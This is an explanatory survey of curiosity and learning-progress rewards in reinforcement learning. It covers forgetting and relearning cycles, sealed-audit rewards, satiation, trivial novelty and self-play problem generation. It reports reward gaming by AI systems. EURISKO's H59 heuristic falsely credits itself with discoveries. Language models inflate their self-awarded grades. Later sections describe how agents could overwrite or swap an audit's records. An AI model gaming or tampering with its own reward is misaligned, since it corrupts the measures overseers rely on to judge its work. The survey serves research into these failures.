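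A similar cycle of forgetting and relearning arose by accident in the video game Minecraft. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) describes a training program that chose which items an agent should practise obtaining, favouring those for which its success rate was rising. The number of items the agent could obtain repeatedly dropped sharply and then recovered. The program responded only to improvement, so it didn't give the agent more practice with underground items when its skill with them began to decline. After another 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the program detected progress on those items again and returned to them. The agent wasn't exploiting its reward, since the program had no goal of causing the forgetting, but the case shows that the cycle arises easily.

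The remedy in Minecraft was to respond to falling success rates as well as rising ones. Many training programs do this by taking the absolute value of the change. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests an agent every 1,000 steps on its ability to reach ten randomly chosen positions, and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The measure of progress is

progress = |sum of the last N scores − sum of the N scores before them| / 2N

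With N = 3, an agent whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has a progress of 0.9/6, or 0.15. An agent whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 has the same progress, so the training program will prioritize the skill that the agent is losing.

Choosing tasks by absolute learning progress can work well. *TeachMyAgent* (2021), a benchmark for programs that choose a learner's tasks, includes a challenge in which the learner suddenly loses everything it has learned. With ALP-GMM, which uses absolute learning progress, the learner recovered quickly and kept improving, while with two of the other programs it never returned to its earlier level. But *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) points out that ALP-GMM may waste computation on behaviour the learner has already mastered if a task is new or the learner hasn't seen it for a while, because the absolute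 change can then be large without any real progress. The paper's remedy is to prefer tasks on which the learner earns higher rewards.

The disagreement mostly disappears once we separate a teacher from a controller. A teacher uses the absolute change as a sign that a task needs attention, and gains nothing if the learner forgets. A controller rewarded with the absolute change gains both when the predictor forgets and when it relearns. *Subjective functions* (2025) raises a related concern about rewarding agents for the size of the difference between expected and actual reward. Such an agent may pursue goals that turn out worse than expected, because it is rewarded for disappointments as much as for pleasant surprises.

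Subtracting reward when the predictor gets worse doesn't always prevent exploitation. Suppose the formula tests the predictor only on the current observation, just before and just after training on it. If the predictor forgets a pattern while the agent is studying something else, the formula doesn't measure the loss. When the agent returns to the pattern, the error is high again, and the agent earns reward for each improvement as it relearns. Schmidhuber's full formula avoids this by scoring the predictor on the whole history at every step.

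### Adjusting to noise forever

Some curiosity rewards measure how much the predictor changes instead of how much it improves. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a deliberately simple setting. At each step, an agent chooses one of several sources of numbers, and a separate predictor for that source updates its estimate of the average:

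new estimate = old estimate + α × (number received − old estimate)

The step size α determines how far the estimate moves towards each new number. A reward called Weight Change equals the size of that movement.

Suppose a source produces random numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and α stays at 0.1. Even after the predictor has found the right average, each new number moves its estimate up or down by about 0.08. These movements cancel out in the long run, but the reward depends only on their size, so the agent keeps earning about 0.08 per number indefinitely, although the predictor has stopped learning.

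In the simplest experiment, one source was constant, two were noisy and one had an average that drifted. A good agent would learn the constant and the averages of the two noisy sources, then spend most of its time on the drifting source, where there was always something new to learn. With a fixed step size, the agent rewarded with Weight Change kept returning to the noisy sources.

Linke and colleagues changed the predictors rather than the reward, using a method called Autostep. It reduces the step size when the errors keep switching between positive and negative, as they do with noise around a known average. When the errors mostly have the same sign, the estimate is lagging behind and the step size stays large. With Autostep, the predictors made only small adjustments to the noisy sources, and the agent came to prefer the drifting source. Linke and colleagues call predictors that regulate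 themselves this way "introspective". Weight Change now led to an average error of 0.108, the lowest of any reward, compared with 0.292 for rewarding the squared error. In a harder test with eight sources, Weight Change again did best, and clearly better than choosing sources at random.

They also found that an agent's interests can look sensible because it learns poorly. One of their rewards was the absolute value of a progress measure like that of Oudeyer and colleagues. In a test where the sources changed roles partway through, this reward led to nearly the right choices when the predictors learned very slowly, but the average error was 0.650. When the predictors learned faster, the agent chose all the sources about equally, and the error was only 0.300. The slow predictors had left more progress to reward.

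The drifting source also gives some reason to reward change instead of improvement. A predictor that follows a moving target makes useful updates at every step, but its error doesn't end up lower. A reward for falling error gives no credit for these updates, and Linke and colleagues found that such rewards could produce worse behaviour in a changing world.

Each predictor in these tests estimated a single number, and Linke and colleagues say it isn't possible to know whether their ideas would work well in large systems. Even with Autostep, Weight Change would still reward a predictor for forgetting what it has learned and for relearning it.

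### Choosing the data for the test

A curious agent's controller chooses what the predictor studies, and the reward usually measures progress on the same data. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) explains that measuring how much a training example helps with the material designers ultimately care about is usually too computationally demanding, or even impossible, so designers measure a substitute instead, such as the fall in error on the task the network has just practised.

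Suppose the designers want a robot to learn how doors behave, but it spends its time looking at floor tiles. Its predictor uses one network for both, so it gets worse at predicting doors as it gets better at predicting tiles. The robot earns reward at every step while losing the knowledge its designers wanted. Comparing errors only within similar situations doesn't help, since the progress on tiles is real. Counting negative progress doesn't help either if the robot stays away from doors.

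The obvious remedy is to test the predictor on material that the agent doesn't choose. This also makes it possible to prove a bound on how far the total reward can exceed the true improvement.

### A signed score on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026) give such a proof in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, a preprint from June. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once somebody optimises it. Their sealed audit is a source of test questions fixed independently of the agent's training. The agent can't select or distort the questions, and it learns about them only through the scores the designers release.

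Let E(θ) be the average loss of a predictor with settings θ on the audit. Loss here is the surprisal of the correct answer, so lower is better. The reward at step t is

r(t) = E(θ(t−1)) − E(θ(t))

The reward is negative if the predictor gets worse. Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.6, then up to 1.9 and down to 1.3. The rewards are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6, and their sum is 0.7, which is also the first loss minus the last. This holds for any number of steps because every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

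r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) = E(θ(0)) − E(θ(T))

The rewards form a telescoping sum, so their total equals how much the agent's predictor has improved on the audit, however the agent behaves along the way. If the loss can't fall below some minimum, the total reward is limited too, so the reward must eventually run out.

The proof takes one line, and the same cancellation already appeared in Schmidhuber's formula. Mittal and Gupta add the precise conditions under which it works, and they checked the core of the argument in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

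The equation adds up rewards without discounting later ones, but an agent that does discount them may prefer changes that leave its predictor worse overall. If it discounts by 1% per step, it would prefer a gain of 0.3 now followed by a loss of 0.4 forty steps later to no change at all, because the later loss is worth only about 0.27 now. Its predictor would end up worse by 0.1, which the undiscounted total would correctly show, but the agent isn't maximising that total.

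#### A limited number of questions

A real audit has a limited number of questions, so its score will differ somewhat from the true average loss. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any predictor the agent could reach. Mittal and Gupta prove that

total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The total reward depends only on the first and last scores, since the others cancel. At worst, the audit makes the first predictor look worse than it is by Δ and the last one look better by Δ, so the reward overstates the true improvement by at most 2Δ. If Δ is 0.05 and the agent has collected 0.7, its predictor has improved by at least 0.6. The 2Δ limit doesn't grow with the number of steps, so the agent can't get around it just by running longer.

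The difficulty is in keeping Δ small. For N possible predictors, n randomly drawn questions and a maximum loss of R, a standard result gives the following bound, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

Δ ≤ R √(log(2N/δ) / 2n)

Mittal and Gupta cap the loss at about 4.6. With 1,000 possible predictors, 512 questions and 95% confidence, the formula gives a Δ of about 0.47, so the agent could collect up to 0.94 in false progress. Reducing this false progress to 0.1 would take about 45,000 questions. A network with a thousand settings, far fewer than modern networks have, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states if each setting can take ten values. With the same 512 questions, the formula then gives a Δ of 6.9, which is more than the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing.

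Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the formula is pessimistic. When they measured Δ directly for small families of predictors, it was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, as the theory predicts, so quadrupling the questions cut Δ by about half. But we can't infer from this how large Δ is for all the predictors a big network could become.

#### Why noise stops paying

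If part of the audit is random, the loss on that part can't fall below its entropy, which Mittal and Gupta call the entropy floor. The agent can earn at most its initial loss on that part minus the entropy. Random material outside the audit earns nothing unless studying it improves the predictor on the audit.

#### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Mittal and Gupta show that the guarantee fails if the designers "clip" the reward, replacing every negative value with zero. Suppose a predictor's loss alternates between 1.0 and 1.5. In each cycle, forgetting raises the loss by 0.5 and relearning lowers it by 0.5. The table includes the absolute-value rule for comparison.

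| Rule | Reward for forgetting | Reward for relearning | Total after 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clipped | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Absolute value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

In their experiment with such cycles, the predictor ended slightly worse than it began, with a total signed reward of −0.072. The clipped reward for the same cycles totaled 1.417, and it exceeded the signed total in all 20 runs, each with a different random seed.

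They also compared progress on the audit with progress on the agent's own stream of training data. Total progress was between 29 and 30 on the stream and between 0.72 and 0.74 on the audit, about 40 times less. The ratio was about the same whether they introduced no bias or moderate bias into the stream. At full bias, the predictor got slightly worse on the audit. Most of the gap probably arose because a predictor always does better on examples it has just trained on, and loses much of that gain as it moves to the next ones. A clever choice of data is a less likely cause, since the gap was there even without bias.

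A predictor can also learn the test itself. When Mittal and Gupta trained one directly on an audit of 24 questions, it appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on fresh questions.

An agent may be able to exploit the scoring without seeing the questions. In another experiment, an attacker could see only its scores on an audit of 200 questions, but could submit 8,000 modified predictors and keep those that scored well. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24, about twice the permitted 2Δ of 1.64, in all 20 runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attacker had reached predictors for which 1.64 was no longer a valid bound. Drawing a fresh sample of questions reduced the excess to 1.37, and releasing less precise or less frequent scores reduced it to zero. The attack also failed when the audit had at least 3,200 questions. It worked only in this small-scale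 version, and the full-scale audit stayed within its limit.

Mittal and Gupta rescaled a predictor's confidence without changing which answer it ranked as most likely. Its loss changed, but its accuracy stayed the same in all 20 runs. An agent rewarded for reducing loss can therefore earn reward by estimating its uncertainty more accurately. This is a real improvement in prediction, but it might disappoint designers who expected more correct answers.

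#### The comparison with other rewards

The main experiment used puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another. It included 24 families of puzzles that a predictor could learn and 8 families of pure noise. A scheduling algorithm chose which family to train on next, and Mittal and Gupta varied only the reward it received. They made 20 runs of 5,000 training steps for each reward. Accuracy is the share of the relevant grid cells that the predictor got right on the audit.

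| Method | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable families only | 0.391 | 0 |
| Signed progress on the audit | 0.387 | 21.9 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0 |
| Errors in imitating a random network | 0.371 | 25.1 |
| Each family in turn | 0.371 | 25.0 |
| ICM (errors in controllable features) | 0.347 | 17.9 |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4 |

Rewarding prediction error did badly, as expected, with half of the training going to noise. The audited reward did best among the methods that had no advance information about which families were learnable. But it beat uniform sampling, which needs no reward, by only 0.011, or about one percentage point, and its share of training on noise was only about three percentage points lower.

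One reason is that this experiment left little room for improvement. A predictor that never trained on noise reached only 0.391, so avoiding noise perfectly improved on uniform sampling by just 0.015, and the audited reward achieved almost three quarters of that gain. A world with a larger share of noise would be a more informative test. This experiment shows that the audited reward does no harm and probably helps a little, but using it requires repeatedly testing the predictor on the audit.

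Mittal and Gupta concede that the lead in accuracy is narrow and consider the reduced training on noise the more robust result. The reduction holds in comparison with prediction error, but ICM, a rival curiosity method, spent even less time on noise and was still much less accurate. An agent can avoid noise and still choose poorly among the things it could learn. All these results come from a single preprint that used one kind of puzzle.

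### Who writes the audit, and who can change it

A sealed audit deals with much more than noise. The robot that studied floor tiles would earn nothing for them if the audit were about doors. An agent that built Yudkowsky's encrypting device would earn nothing from its keys unless learning them improved its answers to the audit's questions. But somebody has to choose the audit's subject in advance, much as somebody has to supply the weights in Looks's version of compression progress. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their theorem doesn't certify that the audit covers everything its users care about.

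A fixed audit also works badly in a changing world. If the doors began to behave differently, an agent that correctly learned the new behaviour might score worse on the old questions and lose reward. Replacing the questions would fix this, but the losses before and after the replacement would come from different tests, so the sum would no longer telescope across the replacement.

The theorem's central assumption is that "the agent cannot alter" the audit. It takes the recorded losses as given and shows that their differences add up correctly. If an agent with a true loss of 1.3 could overwrite the record with zero, it would receive another 1.3 in reward. If it could swap the test questions for ones its predictor already answered well, its score would improve without any learning. Mittal and Gupta didn't give an agent a way to do either in any of their experiments. Their theorem therefore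 limits what an agent can gain by exploiting the score, but it doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the audit.

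## Running out of things to learn, and chasing trivial novelty

An agent may have no way to cheat and still stop earning reward, because it has learned everything the reward measures.

### When there is nothing left to earn

Suppose a predictor starts with an average loss of 3 bits per question on a sealed audit. The answers are partly random, so even the best possible predictor would lose 1 bit per question. Signed rewards add up to the first loss minus the last, so the agent can earn at most 2 bits in its lifetime. Mittal and Gupta call this limit a "finite budget".

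Their theorem doesn't tell us how soon the budget runs out. If each month of study closes half the remaining gap, and the agent earns 1 bit in the first month and 0.5 in the second, only 0.002 bits are left after ten months. By then a controller could hardly tell the reward from random variation in its measurements. A perfect learner would have no budget at all. Schaul, Pape and colleagues point out in *Coherence Progress* that an ideal compressor, which always finds the shortest program for its data, can't make learning progress because it can't improve.

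A satiated agent's behavior depends on its other rewards. If it has an external reward, that reward alone guides the controller once the intrinsic reward reaches zero. Designers may want this for an agent with a task, since it explores first and then does the task.

Once nothing is left to learn, an agent without an external reward has no reason to prefer one action to another. If its controller calculated exactly, it would act at random or repeat the first action on its list, depending on how it breaks ties. A practical controller relies on estimates learned from experience, so it would probably keep returning to wherever it last made progress until those estimates fell too, and then follow chance fluctuations in the score.

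Satiation also makes cheating more attractive. An agent has a reason to build Yudkowsky's encrypting device only if nothing else yields more reward for the same effort, which is easily true once everything else yields none. Even a sealed audit allows some false progress because it has a limited number of questions. An agent that can still make 2 bits of real progress might not pursue this false progress, but it could be the only reward left for a satiated agent.

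### A fixed test or a growing one

In *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, an overview page on his work, Schmidhuber expects agents that can no longer improve their predictions to escape satiation by trying to create new tasks that build on what they already know, until those become boring too. This can work if an agent's score is based on its stored history, because every new task adds to that history. If the score instead comes from an audit with fixed questions, a new skill earns a reward only if it improves the answers to those questions.

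Designers therefore have to choose between a fixed test, which resists exploitation but guarantees that the reward will end, and a test that grows with the agent, which can keep providing reward but may be exploitable again. Neither Schmidhuber nor Mittal and Gupta put it this way.

Suppose the agent's loss has reached its floor of 1 bit, and the designers double the audit by adding new questions on which its loss is 3 bits and the floor is again 1. The average loss rises to 2 bits. If the designers count the rise as negative progress, the agent loses 1 bit of reward and can at most earn it back. If they ignore the rise, the agent can earn an extra bit now and more after every further extension. Its lifetime reward then depends on how often the audit grows and what is added, so the agent benefits from influencing either. Schmidhuber's stored history is the extreme case, because the agent's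 own actions help determine everything that enters it.

A fixed test can provide only a finite amount of reward for learning progress, but if it covered the whole of biology, an agent might take a very long time to exhaust it. People could also add questions that the agent had no part in choosing. But the agent would then have to wait for people to think of good questions, and would get no reward for discoveries they hadn't thought to ask about.

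### Why small variations keep earning reward

An agent can delay running out of things to learn by studying trivial novelties. Suppose its predictor is a neural network and a screen shows it striped wallpaper, with slightly different stripes every time. The network has seen many stripes before, so its first prediction is fairly good, but a short look still improves it by 0.05 bits, and the next wallpaper is just as learnable. If the agent studied the weather instead, its predictions might not improve for 200 looks and then improve by 5 bits over the next 100. That averages about 0.017 bits per look, so a controller that maximises learning progress would stay with the wallpaper.

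A better predictor would eventually learn the whole family of stripes, as Schmidhuber's compressor does with the red boxes, and the reward for them would disappear. The agent could then move on to other easy families, such as checks and spots. Trivial novelty is therefore a danger mainly where the predictor generalises poorly or there are very many easy families.

Learning progress favours easy material by design. According to Schaul and colleagues, a measure of interestingness should assign lower values to patterns that are harder to learn, so that the observer can move on to the next easiest one. This orders a curriculum sensibly if the easy patterns run out, but otherwise the agent never reaches the hard ones.

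Exact repetition is much easier to deal with than variation. Compressing parts of an agent's history together can save bits compared with compressing them separately. Coherence progress, the measure that Schaul and colleagues propose, is how much a new observation increases the average number of bits saved. If an agent sees the same random 1,000-bit string again and again, coherence progress is 500 bits for the second copy, 250 for the third and 125 for the fourth.

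They tried the measure on the Wikipedia articles about 50 animals, always adding the article with the highest coherence progress to the history. Starting with "Human", it selected the chimpanzee, the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard, and it never selected an empty article, a scrambled one or a repeat. In another test, when the history contained only articles about films, another film scored higher than an animal, but the two scored about the same after they added a few animals. The measure rules out noise and repetition, but it seems to favour more of what the agent has already seen, so it would do little to stop an agent from studying endless wallpaper.

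### Two modules that bet against each other

In work that began in 1997, Schmidhuber replaced the single learner with two competing modules. They invent experiments in the form of small programs and bet on the results, and whatever one module wins, the other loses.

Suppose the modules bet one point on whether a program will print an even number. If both expect an even number, there is no bet. If they disagree, the one that is right takes a point from the other. The loser then has a reason to learn how the program works, and once it does, neither module can gain from the experiment. Each module therefore needs experiments whose results it can predict and its opponent can't. A coin toss is no use, because neither module can expect to win more than half of its bets.

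Under this arrangement, the pair cannot inflate their combined reward, because it is always zero. Schmidhuber reports that experiments in his papers from 1991 to 2002 showed that intrinsic rewards can substantially speed up learning towards external goals. That claim covers several designs, so it supports betting only in a general way, and it is more about speed than about whether the agent chooses worthwhile things to learn.

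Betting steers the modules away from what they both already know, but it can still reward trivial novelty. A module that held the key to an encrypted stream could win almost every bet about the next bit, and once its opponent had learned that key, it could switch to another. The opponent could protect itself by refusing to bet on anything it didn't understand, but it would then miss the experiments it could learn most from. The modules can also stop learning too early, because if they share a mistaken belief, they make the same wrong prediction and neither has a reason to test it.

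### The simplest problem still unsolved

PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2011, is a method for training a general problem solver. It searches for the simplest task the solver can't yet perform, along with a change to the solver that would let it perform that task without losing any earlier skills. It then repeats the search with the improved solver.

The solver is much less likely to run out of things to learn here, because a solver with limited abilities will always have some unsolved task left, as long as the method can describe that task and find a solution. The requirement to keep old skills also prevents the solver from forgetting a task in order to learn it again.

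The emphasis on simplicity, however, could lead to trivial novelty. Suppose the solver can sort lists of up to five numbers. The simplest unsolved task may be to sort six, and after that seven. If the solver finds a general sorting algorithm, all longer lists become solvable at once and no longer count as new. But if adding a special case for the next length is always slightly easier than the alternatives, the method could keep doing so for a very long time, and nothing in the rule favors important tasks over trivial ones.

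Keeping old skills also takes more work as they accumulate. After 1,000 tasks, the method has to check that each proposed change leaves all 1,000 intact, unless it can show that the change affects only a few of them.

### Borrowing people's sense of what is interesting

People would soon tire of longer and longer lists, and a language model could probably predict that. Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune used this idea in OMNI (2023), which looks for tasks the agent can currently learn and uses a language model to select the ones people would find interesting. The language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it should have picked up much of people's sense of what is new and worthwhile. Like Looks's weighting, this makes human interests part of the reward, but nobody has to write a list of important subjects. In 2024, Faldor, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach with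 OMNI-EPIC, which also generates the code for the environments.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) doubt that OMNI is a long-term solution, but in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* they accept that its use of a language model works in practice. In an earlier version of the paper, *Position* (2026), they also wrote that such systems can navigate an almost infinite range of tasks while avoiding repetitive ones.

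They object that what teaches a person something may not teach a machine anything, since the two learn differently and know different things. A language model has no special insight into what it could learn next, so its judgment of what is interesting is an "external social heuristic". That judgment may also be a poor guide to subjects people haven't explored.

This is a good objection if the agent is meant to make discoveries beyond human imagination. It is much weaker against OMNI as a filter for trivial novelty, because a novelty is trivial when people wouldn't think it worth knowing. A more practical worry is that the language model may judge a task by its description, so an agent that wrote its own descriptions could learn to make dull tasks sound important.

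### Predicting where progress will come from

An agent normally has to spend time on something to find out how much it can learn from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from more effort, and they ask whether past progress can predict this future progress.

Let B be the agent's compressed record of its experience and o a new object. The agent joins them into one string and looks for ever shorter descriptions of it. If o is random, only B can become shorter. If o contains regularities of its own, the agent can compress it separately. The most interesting case is when o and B help explain each other, as when a new observation makes sense of many old ones. As the agent computes for longer, its best description stays the same length for a while, then gets shorter when the agent makes a discovery.

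Each description consists of a model, which captures the structure, and the details the model leaves out. Suppose the agent has considered models of up to 60 bits, its last discovery came from a 20-bit model, and its best complete description is 160 bits long. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the 40-bit gap between 20 and 60 the stagnation length. The chance of another drop in description length depends on what kinds of strings the agent's world tends to contain, and they consider three possibilities, or priors.

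The Length Prior describes a world where a monkey types random bits, so short strings are more likely. Under the Algorithmic Prior, the monkey types a program and the world contains the program's output, so strings with short descriptions are more likely. The Speed Prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run. The table applies the approximate formulas for these priors to the example.

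| Prior | Chance of another drop | Expected saving if there is a drop (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Halves with each extra bit of stagnation | 2 |
| Algorithmic | Falls at the same rate, but is about 99 times higher | 50 |
| Speed | Practically zero | 50.5 |

Multiplying the higher chance by the larger saving makes the expected progress about 2,475 times greater under the Algorithmic Prior than under the Length Prior. Expected progress is so low under the Speed Prior because it favours strings whose best descriptions run quickly, and the agent would already have found those. Under the other two priors, the time since the last discovery matters most. The size of that discovery and the number of earlier ones make very little difference.

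These results are hard to apply directly. The formulas leave out a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. For a million-bit history, this term could be some multiple of 20 bits, enough to hide a short stagnation. The theory also converts bits of stagnation into running time with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so an agent can't use the theory to work out how many hours without progress are too many.

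Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three simple computing systems. They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. This meant about 120 million programs in a string-rewriting system called 2-Tag, 34 million in the cellular automaton Rule 110, and 2.3 billion in the minimal programming language Brainfuck. In all three, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. Under the Speed Prior, the results were less pessimistic than the theory predicted. These experiments make the pattern more believable, but the Brainfuck programs had no more than 11 instructions, and no agent used the rule to decide what to study.

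An agent that did use it might be especially prone to chasing trivial novelty. The striped wallpaper will always have produced an improvement a moment ago, whereas a difficult science may go years without one. If the agent considers how recent an improvement was but not how large, the wallpaper looks more promising. This is an inference from their result, not a claim they make. They do allow that an experienced agent could use different priors for different subjects, and might expect a mathematical proof, for example, to yield many discoveries over a long period.

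They also suspect that some worlds have a structure that rewards persistence. In weather, living things and the Mandelbrot set, each discovery seems to reveal more puzzles, so a long record of progress should be a better sign of more to come. *Position* recommends building artificial environments with this property. That would postpone satiation without changing the reward, but they concede that nobody has yet worked out how to define a prior that favours such worlds.

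### Language models that set their own problems

Language models that write their own training problems offer a practical test of whether the problems stay varied. Typically, one copy of a model proposes problems and another tries to solve them. The proposer's reward often depends on difficulty and is highest for problems the solver gets right only some of the time.

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, rewarded the proposer for measured improvement instead. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of a small language model, a teacher and a student, and a collection of competition mathematics problems that the model failed to solve in 128 attempts. The teacher never sees these problems. It writes sets of 64 questions with answers, the student trains briefly on each set, and the teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy on a sample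 of the hard problems.

After each trial the student returns to its earlier state, so the teacher can't earn reward by making it forget and relearn. When the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, the researchers "promote" the student that trained on the best set and measure later improvements from that student's level.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct concepts a set of questions contains. The untrained model scored 34.91. Teachers rewarded for the student's measured progress kept most of this variety, scoring 34.66 and 31.99 on two collections of problems, while those rewarded for difficulty scored only 10.82. One of the three difficulty-rewarded teachers also produced questions that gave students little or no improvement on the hard problems, although some of the others taught quite well.

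Measured progress did not ensure that the questions made sense. Another language model judged that 63% of the questions that led to promotions were well posed, but only 32.8% had a fully correct answer. Teachers rewarded for difficulty produced questions that had correct answers more often (55%) but were less useful. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than its answer for a student that is stuck. This is plausible, but it also means that a high reward for progress is weak evidence that any particular question is good.

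SOAR also showed something like satiation. The teacher's reward levelled off, and no run produced more than four promotions. On one collection of unseen problems, fresh students trained on both the promoted questions and the hard problems solved about 19% within 32 attempts at each, compared with 9.6% for students trained on the hard problems alone. Most of the problems were still unsolved, so the teacher had probably run out of ways to help while the student still had much to learn.

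Testing every set of questions by training a student on it takes a lot of computation, so *CompassPlay* (2026) uses an estimate instead. Training on a problem moves the solver's settings in some direction, and CompassPlay rewards the proposer when a new problem would move them in the same direction as a reference problem whose solution is known. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated.

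In an experiment with mathematical theorems, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and that also served as the reference. The proposer learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, and many differed from the original only in their names. With a difficulty reward, the rate of copying had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. SOAR's teacher had nothing to copy because it couldn't see the problems that determined its reward, which may explain why the SOAR result seems to contradict this one.

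The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, which is 1 minus the overlap between the words and symbols of the two statements. A proposal with an overlap of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its reward. Copying stayed below 0.5% from the 60th round to the 150th. Rewarding novelty alone also eliminated copying at the 115th round, but the solver proved on average 7.9 fewer theorems than with the difficulty reward. With the combined reward, it proved 13.6 more. The differences are small for a set of 3,323 theorems, and the researchers ran each method only once, but they suggest that new problems are not necessarily useful. In *OpenSIR* (2025), however, a model that set mathematics problems without a reward for diversity kept repeating similar types.

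*CompassPlay* also reports a less encouraging test of SOAR, rebuilt for a larger model trained on programming tasks. The model's accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2% on programming and from 40.5% to 33.2% on mathematics. The researchers made five changes to the original method and ran it once, for 20 steps, so this is weak evidence against SOAR. But it does show that measuring progress can take a lot of computation and provide little information. Each step required 16 training runs, which produced only two to four different reward values for 256 proposed problems, so the proposer had very little indication of which problems had helped.

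## Whether real systems manipulate a reward they compute themselves

The arguments about delusion boxes and encrypting devices assume an agent that works out which actions bring the most reward and then takes them. Real systems learn from limited experience and may never discover a way to manipulate their score. But a few have had some control over the score that shaped them, and the score then no longer measured what their designers intended. None of the systems described here received a reward for learning progress, so how relevant each case is to such a reward depends on what the system could control.

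### A rule that claimed credit for discoveries

EURISKO, the discovery program whose fixed measure of interest Schmidhuber criticised, stored every concept as a record with named slots. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries, were also records, so the program could use them to write and revise other heuristics. A slot called Worth held a rating of up to 1,000. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives the example of an energy gun in a war game. Its Worth started at 500, and EURISKO eventually lowered the rating to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could easily carry enough armour to withstand the gun. Another slot named the concept's creator, either Lenat or one of the heuristics.

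Johnson reports that during one run, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising although the heuristic did nothing useful. The heuristic, which Johnson said "had learned how to cheat", looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator.

Lenat (1983) tells the same story in *EURISKO*, where he calls the heuristic H59 and says that it quickly reached a Worth of 999. In his version, H59 listed itself among the discoverers whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, while in Johnson's it searched through existing concepts. The difference hardly matters, but the two accounts are not independent, because Johnson had interviewed Lenat.

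In the broad sense used here, H59 was wireheading, because it falsified the record EURISKO used to judge H59's worth. This didn't require a plan. EURISKO generated many variants of its heuristics and kept the ones that rated well, so a rule that raised its own rating would do well whatever else it did. Undirected variation can also produce rules that destroy themselves, but those don't last. One faulty heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had written, and it was among the first that EURISKO eliminated.

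Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics could access all of EURISKO's code, so they could also have accessed any safeguard he added. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

A curious agent that could write to its own record of past errors would be in a position similar to EURISKO's. But EURISKO's ordinary work was editing records like these, so it needed only a small change to make a false entry. A robot that learns by moving around a building would first have to find the record and then discover how to change it.

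### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested self-awarded rewards in a controlled experiment, which they introduce with a formal condition for wireheading. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action manipulates the measurement, always has an expected reward of 1 and is available in every situation. Honest work on the task has an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1. If γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step, then

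value of always manipulating = 1/(1 − γ)

value of working once and then doing whatever is best ≤ r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first value is higher by at least 1 − r, so an optimal agent never works on the task. With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the values are 10 and at most 9.8. The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that a perfect reward is always one action away. It also applies only to an optimal agent, which training may not produce.

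The experiment had two language models of moderate size, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. The external score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures its overlap with a reference summary. Each model trained for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, which makes a model's choices more likely if the reward that follows is above its recent average.

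| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward | Average grade minus average accuracy, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | – |
| Honest | Yes | External score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | about 0.92 |

When Llama's own grades set the reward for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

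The Honest and Selfgrade conditions differ only in whether the grade counts as the reward, so the difference of 0.37 is the best estimate of how much control over the reward added to the inflation. The other 0.55 also appeared in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing. Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence, but part of it may come from ROUGE, which can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the models in the Honest condition inflated their grades very little or graded themselves too low. In the Selfgrade condition, they inflated their film review grades by about 0.20.

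Mistral got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. However, in the Selfgrade condition, a correct answer earns nothing extra if the model gives itself full marks regardless. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add single digits and the training did little to remove that skill.

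The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training will find a manipulation that is easy and available from the start. The models could already produce high grades without exploration, so REINFORCE only had to make those grades more common. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that must first discover how to tamper. Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two models and a very simple manipulation, and that larger models might resist it or exploit it more subtly.

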